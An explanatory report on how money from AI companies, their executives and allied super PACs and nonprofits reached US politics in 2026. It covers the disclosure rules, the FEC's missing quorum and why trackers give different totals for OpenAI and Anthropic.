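# When executives, PACs and trade associations spend on politics: what counts as an AI company's own position

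## The routes by which AI companies' money reaches politics

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) reach American politics by several routes: their own funds, committees that collect money from their staff, nonprofit groups, trade associations and lobbyists. Their executives and investors also give privately, which can make it hard to tell whose politics the money represents. The best-known case is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In its June 1 statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), the company said it had made no donations to super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Yet its president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that campaigns against strict AI regulation. Gizmodo traced the money to two gifts of $12.5 million in the federal records for 2025. The company's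 statement can still be true if, as OpenAI says, the Brockmans gave as private citizens and not for the company. Whether outsiders should accept that account is a question of attribution, which means deciding when to treat an act by a person or an outside group as the act or position of a company.

### What the law allows on each route

The law sets different rules for each route, and several of them turn on the idea of an independent expenditure, which is spending for or against a candidate that the spender has not coordinated with any campaign. The main rules are these, as the Campaign Legal Center's *PACs, Super PACs and More* and the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that enforces federal campaign finance law, set them out:

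| Route | Who may fund it | What the money may do | Are donors named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury money: a company's own funds | The company | Pay for independent expenditures; go to super PACs, nonprofits and trade associations; never to a federal candidate | Depends on who receives it |
| Company PAC: a political action committee that a company sets up, in law a "separate segregated fund" | Individuals associated with the company, up to $5,000 a year each | Go to candidates, usually up to $5,000 per election; pay for independent expenditures | Yes |
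| Super PAC | Individuals, companies and unions, without limit; no foreign nationals or federal contractors | Pay for independent expenditures without limit; never go to candidates or parties | Yes |
| 501(c)(4) group: a "social welfare" nonprofit | Individuals and companies, without limit | Pay for lobbying, issue campaigns and some election work, including gifts to super PACs | Generally no |
| Trade association: a body that lobbies for its member companies, usually a 501(c)(6) nonprofit | Mostly the member companies | Much the same as a 501(c)(4) group | Generally no |
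| Lobbying: paid work to persuade legislators and officials | The company | Argue for or against bills and rules | The company and its spending appear in federal reports |

A company may control its PAC and pay the running costs, but the money for candidates has to come from employees' own funds. According to the FEC's *Who can and can't contribute to the SSF*, the company may not reimburse donors or raise their salaries so that they can give. Management can therefore end up choosing which candidates receive the employees' money. The sums are also small by current standards. A company PAC would need 5,000 people giving the maximum to match the Brockmans' $25 million in a single year.

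Super PACs have no such limit, but they must stay independent of candidates and report their donors to the FEC, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. The Campaign Legal Center, which advocates tighter rules, argues that illegal coordination is common in both parties and that the FEC has never fined a super PAC for it.

It can be hard to tell who paid for political spending by 501(c)(4) groups and trade associations. Election work cannot be such a group's primary purpose, which people often take to mean that it must be less than half of the group's spending. Within that limit, the group can take a company's money and pass some of it to a super PAC, whose public report then names only the group. However, since a 2018 court decision, nonprofits that pay for independent expenditures have had to name donors who gave in order to influence a federal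 election, as the law firm Wiley describes in *FEC Emergency Rule Affirms Greater Donor Disclosure Requirements for Nonprofits*. Donors who give for general purposes can still remain unnamed.

Lobbying is easy to attribute to a company, since the company pays for it and is named in the reports. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR story, cites figures from the nonprofit Issue One showing that OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent $50.9 million on lobbying Congress in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI spent $1.02 million and its rival Anthropic spent $1.56 million. The Brockmans' gift was roughly 25 times what OpenAI spent on lobbying that quarter, which partly explains why people who want to know where OpenAI stands look at its president's donations.

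OpenAI's denials cover only some of these routes. In June the company said it had not given to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and that it had no employee-funded PAC. It did not mention gifts to 501(c)(4) groups or dues to trade associations. The statement therefore does not rule out all funding of political groups, though the omission does not prove that OpenAI made such payments.

### What changed in 2010

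Before 2010, federal law barred companies from using treasury money to urge the election or defeat of a federal candidate. Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, wanted to show a film about Hillary Clinton through cable companies during the 2008 primaries and sued because it feared civil and criminal penalties. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, decided on January 21, 2010, the Supreme Court struck down the ban on independent expenditures by corporations, reasoning that such spending neither corrupts nor appears to corrupt. According to the FEC's summary, the ruling kept the ban on corporate gifts to candidates and upheld disclosure requirements. Two months later, a federal appeals court decided *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, brought by individuals who wanted to pool their money for independent spending. The law capped what each could give to a group like theirs at $5,000 a year. The court held that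 if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can gifts to a group that does nothing else, and it struck down the cap. By the FEC's account, the duties to register and report remained. That July, the FEC's advisory opinion *AO 2010-11* relied on both rulings to conclude that companies as well as individuals could give without limit to such committees. These committees are now called super PACs, and each of the Brockmans' two gifts was 2,500 times the old cap.

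The judges also touched on whose speech the money buys. In *Citizens United* the Supreme Court said that shareholders who dislike a company's politics could correct them through the procedures of corporate democracy. That may work if the company spends treasury money and the shareholders find out, but they have no vote on how its president spends his own fortune. In *SpeechNow.org* the trial judge, who at first let the cap stand, described the committee as a legally separate organisation that speaks as its donors' proxy. That leaves open the harder question of whether a donor who runs a company is acting for himself or for the company.

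### The networks of 2026 and the fight over state law

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook. Most of its money comes from the Brockmans, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (an OpenAI investor), and that firm's two founders. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, consists of three super PACs and a 501(c)(4) group, Public First Action. Meta funds its own network, which includes a committee set up to fight state AI bills, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players*. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the cycle, according to the tracker Tech Influence Watch, cited in Stan (2026), *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

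The three differ in how directly they are tied to a company. Meta uses treasury money. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given treasury money to Public First Action on condition that none of it goes to elections, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself. Leading the Future has also taken company money, from donors including Andreessen Horowitz and the AI startup Perplexity, but its link to OpenAI is through an individual.

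Leading the Future and Public First disagree mostly about preemption, meaning a federal law that blocks or overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress has been slow to regulate AI, and states have passed their own laws. New York's RAISE Act, for example, requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Opponents of such laws say that fifty sets of rules would stifle innovation. Anthropic, when announcing a gift, described Public First Action as opposing a federal freeze on state action "without adequate federal safeguards". That position seems to allow preemption if the safeguards are adequate. In a Democratic primary in Manhattan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety,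 so it is hard to tell from the result what voters think of regulation.

The first big attempt at preemption came in 2025, when the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws inside a budget bill and the Senate removed it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million push*, reported that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had both supported the moratorium. If so, OpenAI itself had leaned towards preemption before Leading the Future existed. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and cut states with "onerous" ones off from some federal broadband money. The White House followed with a legislative framework in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override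 conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued at each step that the administration lacks the power to preempt state law. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were regulating more anyway.

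By the end of 2026 the debate had shifted to what kind of preemption Congress might write. A federal ceiling would bar states from going further than the national rule, while a floor would displace only weaker state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan called for a floor instead. Democrats take over the House in January, but Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill still has to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation.

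### Who relies on attribution

OpenAI declares its support for "thoughtful regulation" and "strong safety standards". A company could say that whether it wants to limit how strict the rules can be or to set a minimum standard. Outsiders therefore look at a company's revealed political behaviour, meaning what its spending, lobbying and positions on bills show about what it wants. To do this, they need to know which spending is the company's own.

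Legislators have the most immediate use for the information. Molly White, the researcher who runs Tech Influence Watch, told NPR that these super PACs spend largely to send a message to other candidates who might favour stricter rules. A member of Congress might hear from OpenAI's lobbyists that the company welcomes safety standards, yet expect millions of dollars in hostile advertising if she votes for them. She would like to know whether both reflect the company's position. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reports that advocacy groups have already asked a group of Democrats to refuse Leading the Future's support.

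The evidence about voters is thinner. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races also lost. Voters may have been reacting to data centres or the Republican Party rather than to who paid for the advertisements. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The observers he interviewed took this as a sign that the donors knew how unpopular AI had become.

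Staff have reacted more visibly. At a meeting in May, OpenAI employees questioned Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, about Leading the Future, according to Inc. (2026). In the autumn, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give the group a second $25 million, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits the employees for his decision.

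Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability, a nonprofit that presses companies to disclose their political spending, told Inc. that top executives' contributions "can pose a serious risk to a company". An article on the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, compared the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future with an AI safety agreement that Brockman had recently signed. It suggested that the fight over regulation could affect AI companies' valuations as they go public.

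### Two ways to get it wrong

One mistake is to blame a company for a private act. Journalists make it easily because "OpenAI" is shorter than "OpenAI's president and his wife". *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) refers to super PACs "backed by OpenAI and a16z" (a16z is Andreessen Horowitz), although the donor on OpenAI's side was Brockman. NPR's story likewise describes Anthropic as "backing super PACs", which omits the nonprofit and the condition on its gifts. This habit is unfair, and it creates bad incentives. If the public will blame a company for its executives' donations whatever it does, the company gains nothing by keeping its own money out of elections, and it has a reason to police what its employees do with theirs.

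The opposite mistake is to let a company avoid responsibility for political spending because an individual made the donation. A company with billionaire founders could leave the election spending to them, get the legislation it wants, and keep promising to support safety rules. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, accuses OpenAI of roughly this and says the company is lying when it distances itself from Leading the Future. The group is an opponent of OpenAI, and the size of Brockman's gift doesn't prove the accusation, since a rich man with strong opinions might give as much on his own account.

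Statements from people inside the network would be better evidence, and there are a few. Nathan Leamer directs Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) group linked to Leading the Future. In May 2026 he wrote in a text message that four separate entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them", according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. He later added that the "corporate funders all have a say", though they deal with the two men who run Leading the Future and not with him. The message alone does not show whether Leamer meant that OpenAI was paying or was using the company's name for its president, as reporters do.

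## What disclosure law reveals and what it hides

Federal records show the exact amount the Brockmans gave, $25 million, because it went to a super PAC, which must disclose its donors. Leamer has said that OpenAI was one of four funders of his project, Build American AI, but this can't be checked in those records because the project is a 501(c)(4) group, which generally doesn't have to disclose its donors.

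### Following a dollar

A super PAC has to report the name, address, occupation and employer of every individual who gives it more than $200 in a calendar year. The treasurer must make "best efforts" to get these details, so a committee that asks properly and gets no answer still complies. Journalists can use the employer entry to search for people at OpenAI who gave to a campaign, but the entry would be the same whether an executive gave on his own account or because his company asked him to.

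Super PACs disclose their donors and spending in regular reports, filed monthly or quarterly in an election year. Those on the quarterly schedule report only twice in an odd-numbered year. Super PACs must also file rapid reports, which cover only independent expenditures, within 48 hours once their spending on a race reaches $10,000, and within 24 hours for sums of $1,000 or more in the last 20 days before the vote. Voters can therefore learn quickly what a super PAC is buying, but may wait months to learn who is paying. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* describes Lead Left PAC, which spent over $2.4 million on Democratic primaries in 2026 and timed its activity so that its donors' names would come out only after people had voted. The Center concedes that the timing is legal.

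A Texas ad shows what disclosure can reveal when it works. Before the March primary, the Texas Tribune reported, a group called American Mission spent about $372,000 airing an ad that presented a Republican candidate, Chris Gober, as a "MAGA warrior". The ad did not mention AI. FEC records show that American Mission received $10 million from Leading the Future, whose own donors include the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's two founders. Because the super PAC pools its money, the records don't show which donor's money paid for the ad. Leading the Future had reported no independent expenditures as of late April, so a search for its own ads would have found none. It had instead funded American Mission, which backs Republicans, and given another $10 million to Think Big, which backs Democrats.

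Disclosure usually stops when political money reaches a nonprofit. The public knows about Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action because Anthropic announced it. Another company could have given the same amount and said nothing. According to press reports, Build American AI has paid social media influencers to promote the American AI industry, but it has not had to disclose who provided the money.

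Researchers can sometimes identify a nonprofit's donors indirectly, mostly from records kept by the givers. Issue One's *Dark Money Illuminated Report Methodology* explains how its researchers identified donors to 15 politically active nonprofits between 2010 and 2016. They searched the tax returns of other nonprofits, which must list the grants they make, along with labour unions' financial reports, companies' securities filings and voluntary corporate disclosures. The voluntary disclosures showed that about 100 companies had paid the US Chamber of Commerce. But these methods are slow, because a nonprofit that made a grant in 2026 can, with an extension, wait until November 2027 to file the tax return that lists it. They also reveal little about a company that chooses not to disclose its gifts.

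### Rules for money that passes through other hands

Congress and the FEC anticipated that some donors would use go-betweens, and several rules try to identify the person behind the payment.

The broadest is a ban on giving in another person's name, in section 30122 of title 52 of the US Code. It covers the real donor, anyone who knowingly lends a name and any committee that knowingly accepts the money. The ban applies to super PACs too. In 2024 the Campaign Legal Center accused Ardleigh Impact Corporation, registered in Delaware the year before, of hiding the source of more than $2.5 million given to six federal committees. A more recent complaint, described in CREW's *FEC should investigate Alaska nonprofit and super PAC’s apparent straw donor scheme*, concerns an obscure nonprofit that gave millions to a super PAC in the 2026 Alaska Senate race. (CREW is the watchdog group Citizens for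 Responsibility and Ethics in Washington.)

Such cases are hard to prove. A corporation may lawfully give its own money, so the accuser has to show that someone else supplied the money to be passed on. The evidence is usually in bank records that only an investigator can demand. By the complainants' account, three Republican commissioners rejected the allegations in a 2024 case about transfers among conservative groups partly because the complainants could not give the dates on which about $3.3 million had moved. No one had been required to publish those dates. The Justice Department can prosecute knowing and wilful violations as crimes without waiting for the FEC, but it too needs evidence of where the money came from.

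The earmarking rule is narrower, covering only money for candidates. If a donor gives money through an intermediary to a particular candidate, the law treats the donor as the giver, and the intermediary must report both the donor and the intended recipient. This works well for routine donations, and the online platforms ActBlue and WinRed report the people who give through them. But the rule does not require a nonprofit to name the people whose money it passes to a super PAC for independent spending.

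Whether a gift from a limited liability company (LLC) is also attributed to its owners depends on the company's tax status. If the LLC files taxes as a partnership, the FEC attributes the gift to both the company and its partners. If it has a single human owner and has not chosen corporate taxation, the gift counts as the owner's. If it has chosen to pay tax as a corporation, the FEC treats it as one, and the owners' names need not appear. One of the largest entries in Leading the Future's records is $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz, given through a16Z Capital Management LLC. That LLC's tax status determines whether its partners should be listed beside it. Ordinary corporations also need not name their owners. American Mission reported $250,000 from Lonsdale Enterprises, Inc., and the company's connection to Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, emerged only through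 press reports.

The rule for nonprofits comes from *CREW v. FEC*. CREW had complained that Crossroads GPS, a conservative nonprofit, spent heavily on the 2012 Senate race in Ohio without naming its donors. The FEC's regulation then required a nonprofit to name only people who had given to further the specific expenditure it was reporting. Few donors give money for one particular advertisement, and Issue One notes that this was often by design. In 2018 a federal court struck down the regulation because the statute required broader disclosure, and an appeals court agreed in 2020. Nonprofits must now name anyone who gave more than $200 to influence federal elections or to support the group's independent expenditures in general.

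The exception for general-purpose gifts remains, and outsiders will find it hard to prove what a donor intended. The ruling also does not cover donors to a nonprofit that gives to a super PAC instead of buying advertisements itself. It would not apply to a gift on Anthropic's stated terms, which prohibit election use. That condition may well keep Anthropic's money out of campaigns, but it also means federal law would not have required anyone to disclose the gift.

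The disputes continued after the decision. In 2020 the Campaign Legal Center accused the nonprofit Big Tent Project of illegally hiding the donors behind more than $4.8 million of advertising in the Democratic presidential primary (Common Dreams, 2020).

### Leading the Future's Delaware companies

Super PACs, like other political committees, must also report the name and address of everyone they pay more than $200 in a year, with the date, amount and purpose of each payment. In a complaint filed with the FEC on May 5, the Campaign Legal Center (2026) alleged that American Mission and Think Big were evading this rule. American Mission had paid Summit Ridge Media Group LLC $4.1 million of the $4.4 million it had spent. Think Big had paid Lantern Production Consultants LLC $6.5 million of its $6.7 million.

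Both companies registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, and list mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. The Center found no website for either and no clients outside Leading the Future's network. Yet the super PACs reported paying them for a wide range of work, including polling, research, television advertising, direct mail and several kinds of consulting from Lantern. The Center concluded that other firms were almost certainly doing the work and that the two LLCs existed to keep those firms' names out of the reports.

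The sums grew over the year. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises the figures Sledge published in The Intercept in late October: $17.4 million through Summit Ridge since December and $21.3 million through Lantern, or $38.7 million in all. In a July report, American Mission (2026) listed $48,951.63 to Summit Ridge for text messaging in a Wyoming race, but did not disclose who sent the messages. The campaign group Tech Oversight (2026) says Leading the Future itself pays its communications and strategy consultants through another company, Prusik Partners LLC.

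A committee does not have to list every subcontractor. In 1983 the FEC told Walter Mondale's presidential campaign that it could leave out its media firm's own purchases because the firm was separate from the campaign, negotiated with it at arm's length and expected to have other clients. The Center argues that Summit Ridge and Lantern meet none of these conditions. It also cites cases in which the FEC acted against campaigns that had used one vendor to hide another. In the best-known case, Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in 1996, paid for phone calls through his media firm because he did not want voters to connect him with the calling company, which had links to the white supremacist David Duke.

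Jenkins admitted what he had done in that case, but the evidence against the AI super PACs is circumstantial. The complaint does not identify any hidden vendors, and according to the complaint itself, public records do not show whether the two LLCs have their own officers or employees. Still, two independent agencies would be unlikely to register on the same day and work almost exclusively for two super PACs with a common funder. Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's questions, but it had earlier told Wired that its tactics were legal.

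American Mission might have a defence. In 2022 three Republican commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint about MAGA PAC, a committee of Donald Trump's. They argued in part that a committee has to name a subcontractor only if the go-between merely passes on the money. That reading might protect American Mission if Summit Ridge does some real work, such as planning where ads should run. The Center rejects that reading as legally flawed and has gone to court over the dismissal.

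The secrecy may also have fairly ordinary motives. The Campaign Legal Center points out that political consultants usually work for one party, and some may not want their clients to know that they also serve a network that supports both. Others may want to avoid publicity for working against AI regulation.

The Delaware companies hide who received the money but don't affect the disclosure of donors, so the Brockmans' names still appear in Leading the Future's reports. Without the recipients' names, outsiders lose a way to see who runs the network day to day. If a consulting firm worked for both OpenAI and Think Big, a full list of vendors would help to show it. Sharing a firm would not make Think Big's ads OpenAI's, but it would be better evidence of a connection than a donor's employer listed beside a donation. Shared vendors can also matter to the separate question of whether a super PAC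 has illegally coordinated with a candidate.

### A regulator without a quorum

The FEC had too few members to act on the complaint. It has six seats and needs four votes to open an investigation, settle a case or issue a rule. It lost its quorum on May 1, 2025, after resignations and President Trump's removal of its Democratic chair, Ellen Weintraub. Leading the Future registered that August, so it did all its fundraising and spending during the 2026 campaign while the FEC could not penalise it.

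The disclosure system kept running. *Statement on One Year Without Quorum*, by the agency's chair, Broussard (2026), explains that staff still reviewed reports, published data and accepted complaints, and lawyers still recommended how to handle those complaints, but they could not resolve any. Raw Story's *'We are hobbled'* (2026) puts the backlog in October at 307 cases, up from 154 a year earlier. Adav Noti, a former senior FEC lawyer who runs the Campaign Legal Center, called this "blanket impunity for lawbreaking". He has an interest, since his group's complaints are among those waiting, but a lawyer at the conservative National Legal and Policy Center made much the same criticism.

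Complainants can also sue the FEC for failing to act, and if a court rules in their favour and the agency still does nothing, they can sue the accused group directly. In a court notice of April 6, the FEC (2026) said that without a quorum it could not authorise a defence to one such lawsuit against it. The lack of a defence could in principle help a complainant, though the process is slow and expensive.

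In February 2026 Trump announced two nominees to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but the Senate did not hold a hearing until November 17, two weeks after the midterms (News From The States, *US Senate seeks to restore campaign finance watchdog during lame-duck session*, 2026). By then dozens of complaints were likely to end in dismissal, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026). A committee advanced the nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on a party-line vote on December 1 (Greenwood, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, 2026). On December 7 the full Senate was preparing to vote on them along with more than 100 other nominees (Greenwood, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, 2026).

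Their confirmation would give the FEC four members, so every decision that needs four votes would have to be unanimous. The complaint about the Delaware companies would then fail if either new commissioner shared their predecessors' view of MAGA PAC. There is still time to pursue it, because the government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty. But any penalty could be small. In the 12 months before it lost its quorum, the FEC closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties, an average of less than $6,000 a case. A network with tens of millions of dollars could treat a fine of that size as a minor expense.

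### What lobbying reports leave out

Lobbying is disclosed under a separate law, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which does not depend on the FEC. A company with lobbyists on its staff files a quarterly form called an LD-2, and so does any outside lobbying firm it hires. The form gives the total spent or received (rounded to the nearest $10,000), the lobbyists' names, the bills and issues they worked on, and whether they contacted the House, the Senate or particular agencies. Officials in Congress refer suspected violations to the US attorney in Washington.

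The form doesn't show which side the company took. If OpenAI lists a preemption bill, its lobbyists may have wanted to pass it, defeat it or change one sentence. It also doesn't break down spending by bill, so nobody can tell how much of OpenAI's quarterly total went to preemption and how much to, say, energy or copyright. Colorado requires lobbyists to state their clients' positions on state bills, but for bills in Congress, outsiders have to rely on public letters, testimony and reporting.

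The law also leaves out some of the most influential people. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their working time for the company over three months. A chief executive who has dinner with a senator will rarely meet that test, so the company need not name them on the form.

A second form, the LD-203, covers political giving. Companies that lobby and their individual lobbyists file it twice a year, listing contributions of $200 or more to federal candidates, party committees and the "leadership PACs" that politicians run, as well as payments for events that honour officials. The statute's list does not include super PACs or 501(c)(4) groups. Issue One found that lobbyists occasionally reported gifts to such nonprofits anyway, but an empty form does not prove that a company made none. Executives who are not registered lobbyists do not file the form,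 however much they give.

One provision nearly addresses the question that Leamer's text message raised. When a group hires lobbyists, their registration must name any other organisation that pays more than $5,000 a quarter towards the lobbying and actively helps to plan, supervise or control it. If Build American AI lobbied Congress with its corporate funders' money and under their guidance, the registration would generally have to name those funders.

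That is far from certain, for several reasons. The Act covers contacts with officials and the work behind them, but not campaigns to win over the public. A company that pays for influencers or television ads can therefore direct a group closely without triggering the duty. A group can also leave a funder off the form if the group's website names it as a member or contributor, unless that funder largely runs the lobbying. The provision does not require information about individual donors, so Brockman could pay for a group's lobbying himself and stay off its forms, but OpenAI could not if it also helped to direct the work.

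### California, New York and the European Union

Other governments have gone further in making groups name the original source of their money, though none does so in every case.

California comes closest for elections. A nonprofit that spends more than $50,000 on state campaigns within 12 months generally has to register and name donors. The state assumes that the group spent its most recent donations first and works backwards until they cover the amount. This means no one has to prove what each donor intended, a requirement that is the main weakness of the federal rule. California adopted the system after $11 million passed through a chain of out-of-state nonprofits into its 2012 ballot campaigns. Issue One says the state regulator later released a badly redacted donor list from its investigation, which news organisations used to identify many of the donors. But a donor who forbids political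 use of a gift stays off the reports, so California's rule would not expose a gift on Anthropic's terms either.

New York requires any LLC that spends money on state politics to disclose its direct and indirect owners and the share each one holds, whatever its tax status. Organisations that spend more than $15,000 a year and more than 3 percent of their budget on lobbying must name each source that gave them over $2,500. A New York legislator could therefore learn much more about a nonprofit campaigning against the RAISE Act than a member of Congress could learn about a similar group under federal law. But a funder that is itself a nonprofit does not automatically have to name its own donors. In 2016 the state adopted broader disclosure duties for charities and 501(c)(4) groups, but a federal court struck them down in 2019 for violating donors' First Amendment rights.

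The EU Transparency Register covers lobbying of the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission, not election spending. Groups that do not represent commercial interests must name any contributor who provides more than €10,000 and more than 10 percent of their budget. If a think tank got most of its budget from a foundation financed by an AI company, its entry would name the foundation but not the company. Companies and business groups report their estimated lobbying spending instead of their contributors, so an advocacy group that registers as representing the AI industry discloses less about its funding than a charity does.

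## Why the same donations give different totals for one company

OpenAI has put nothing, $12.6 million, $25 million or about $50 million into the 2026 elections, depending on who is counting. The counters mostly agree on the facts. The Brockmans made two gifts of $12.5 million to Leading the Future, and Gizmodo found two more of the same size, one from each spouse, to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. Counters can include none, one, two or all four of these gifts in OpenAI's total, depending on whose money they treat as the company's and which recipients they consider relevant.

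### From zero to $50 million

OpenAI puts its own total at zero. In its June statement, it counted only treasury money and promised to be transparent if its approach changed. Later federal records don't contradict that total. In early December, *Leading the Future*, a page by Molly White's newsletter Citation Needed on her tracker Tech Influence Watch, listed the network's top donors, and the Brockmans were the only ones from OpenAI's side. Neither the statement nor the records cover gifts to nonprofits.

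The $12.6 million figure comes from a tracker run by Transformer, a publication about AI politics. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, its software collects new FEC filings every six hours and assigns each donor to a company by the employer named in the filing. The tracker covers selected committees with known ties to the AI industry. In June, its *OpenAI* page showed $12.5 million from Greg Brockman to Leading the Future and $103,550 from other staff to three candidates.

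Anna Brockman's matching gift was missing, probably because the software had no employer to match. Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026) lists her employer as "information requested per best efforts". The couple's gifts to MAGA Inc. were also missing, presumably because Transformer does not class it as an AI committee.

Counting both Brockmans' gifts to Leading the Future gives a total of $25 million. Citation Needed counts them this way on its page about the network, where the list of related companies shows an AI company as having given $25 million, a sum that only the Brockmans' gifts match. The figure was still correct in December because the couple had not donated again.

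The highest total comes from another page of White's tracker, Citation Needed's *Companies*. On July 9, the page showed $199 million in political contributions from 18 AI-related companies and attributed 25 percent, or just under $50 million, to OpenAI. The four Brockman gifts add up to $50 million, so OpenAI's total appears to include the money for MAGA Inc.

The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, wrongly states that Brockman has donated at least $50 million to Leading the Future. The couple promised that much but gave only half, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). White's $50 million figure doesn't confirm the watchdog's, because White counts gifts the couple made to two committees, while the watchdog counts the full amount they promised to one.

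Leading the Future's own claims can mislead in the same way. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to a CNBC article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reprinted. But its *FEC Form 3X* (2026), the official report for 2025, shows receipts of $50.3 million. Pledges and money held by its nonprofit may explain the gap, but no public record shows how much of each there was.

### How the counters choose

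White's totals include contributions from executives, senior employees and major investors that "appear connected to their role in the industry", and she acknowledges in Citation Needed's *Frequently asked questions* that "I make judgment calls here." She also counts ordinary gifts to parties and candidates, because she wants to track where the industry's money goes and not only what reaches its own PACs. An AI company's total can therefore include a gift to Trump's super PAC.

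Her criteria do not mention spouses, but OpenAI's total could hardly reach $50 million without Anna Brockman's donations. Counting them seems reasonable, since the couple gave identical amounts to the same two groups. A stricter researcher could still exclude Anna Brockman's donations, which would halve the total.

OpenSecrets, a nonprofit whose company totals journalists often use, adds gifts from a company's employees and their families to the company's total, whatever the donor's reasons. Anna Brockman's gifts would count because of her marriage, and so would $500 that an engineer gave to a school friend's campaign.

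A company's total also depends on how its name is matched. Sunlight Foundation's *In Depth with Campaign Finance Data* (2011) describes two tools that the open-government group built on the same records. One returned every entry containing the words "Ernst" and "Young" and let users check each one. The other, which produced the published totals, counted only exact matches for "Ernst & Young" to avoid including a record by mistake. Name matching is still a problem. Transformer lists the startup Perplexity as "Perplex Ai Inc.", which an exact search for its usual name would miss.

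Andreessen Horowitz's donations carry the opposite risk, of being counted twice. Leading the Future's records list $50 million from the firm's LLC, while both trackers list $25 million from each of the firm's two founders. These must be the same $50 million, because the super PAC has raised only about $75 million, a third of it from the Brockmans. Adding the firm's gifts to its founders' would give a false total of $100 million.

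The filings also contain errors. They list more than $300,000 from OpenAI's staff across 162 donations, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. One donor, listed at OpenAI for $17,500 of gifts, had left for Anthropic in 2024. The mistake is trivial next to the Brockmans' millions, but it is almost 6 percent of what the rest of the staff gave, and it credits an Anthropic employee's money to OpenAI.

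A company total can also combine money for opposing sides. The $12.6 million on Transformer's June page includes $50,000 that OpenAI employees gave to Alex Bores and $12.5 million for the network that spent heavily to defeat him.

Some trackers avoid assigning money to companies. Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) adds up receipts by committee, and by June 12 its total was more than $237 million across 17 PACs. This method still requires someone to decide which committees to include, and the total doesn't show how much to attribute to a single company such as OpenAI.

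### Why Anthropic's range is narrower

Anthropic's total varies much less. In July Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million gift to Public First Action, which brought its support to $40 million. Transformer's *Anthropic* lists the same $40 million as corporate donations and separately lists $5.29 million from individuals, with a note that staff donations may not reflect the company's views. Including the individual donations raises the total by 13 percent. White's July page attributed 10 percent of $199 million, or about $20 million, to Anthropic, but that was before the second gift.

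| What the counter includes | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury money the company has acknowledged | $0 | $40 million |
| Treasury money that may be used in elections | $0 | $0, on the terms of its gifts |
| Treasury money plus gifts matched by employer | $12.6 million (June) | $45.3 million |
| Gifts to the main AI network each side supports, from the company or its people | $25 million | About $43 million |
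| Tech Influence Watch's company total in July | About $50 million | About $20 million, before the second gift |

Anthropic's range is narrow because the company itself gave nearly nine-tenths of the money, so nobody has to decide whom the donor represented. By contrast, almost all of OpenAI's total came from one couple. If Anthropic had not announced its gifts, a tracker relying on FEC data might have found only the $5.29 million from individuals. These totals can make a company that discloses its gifts look like a bigger spender than one that hides them.

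The counting rule can change which company appears to have given more. OpenAI was far ahead in White's July figures. Leaving out MAGA Inc. and including Anthropic's second gift puts Anthropic ahead, about $43 million to $25 million. But counting only money available for elections excludes Anthropic's $40 million, which puts the Brockmans far ahead again.

### Following a share of the spending

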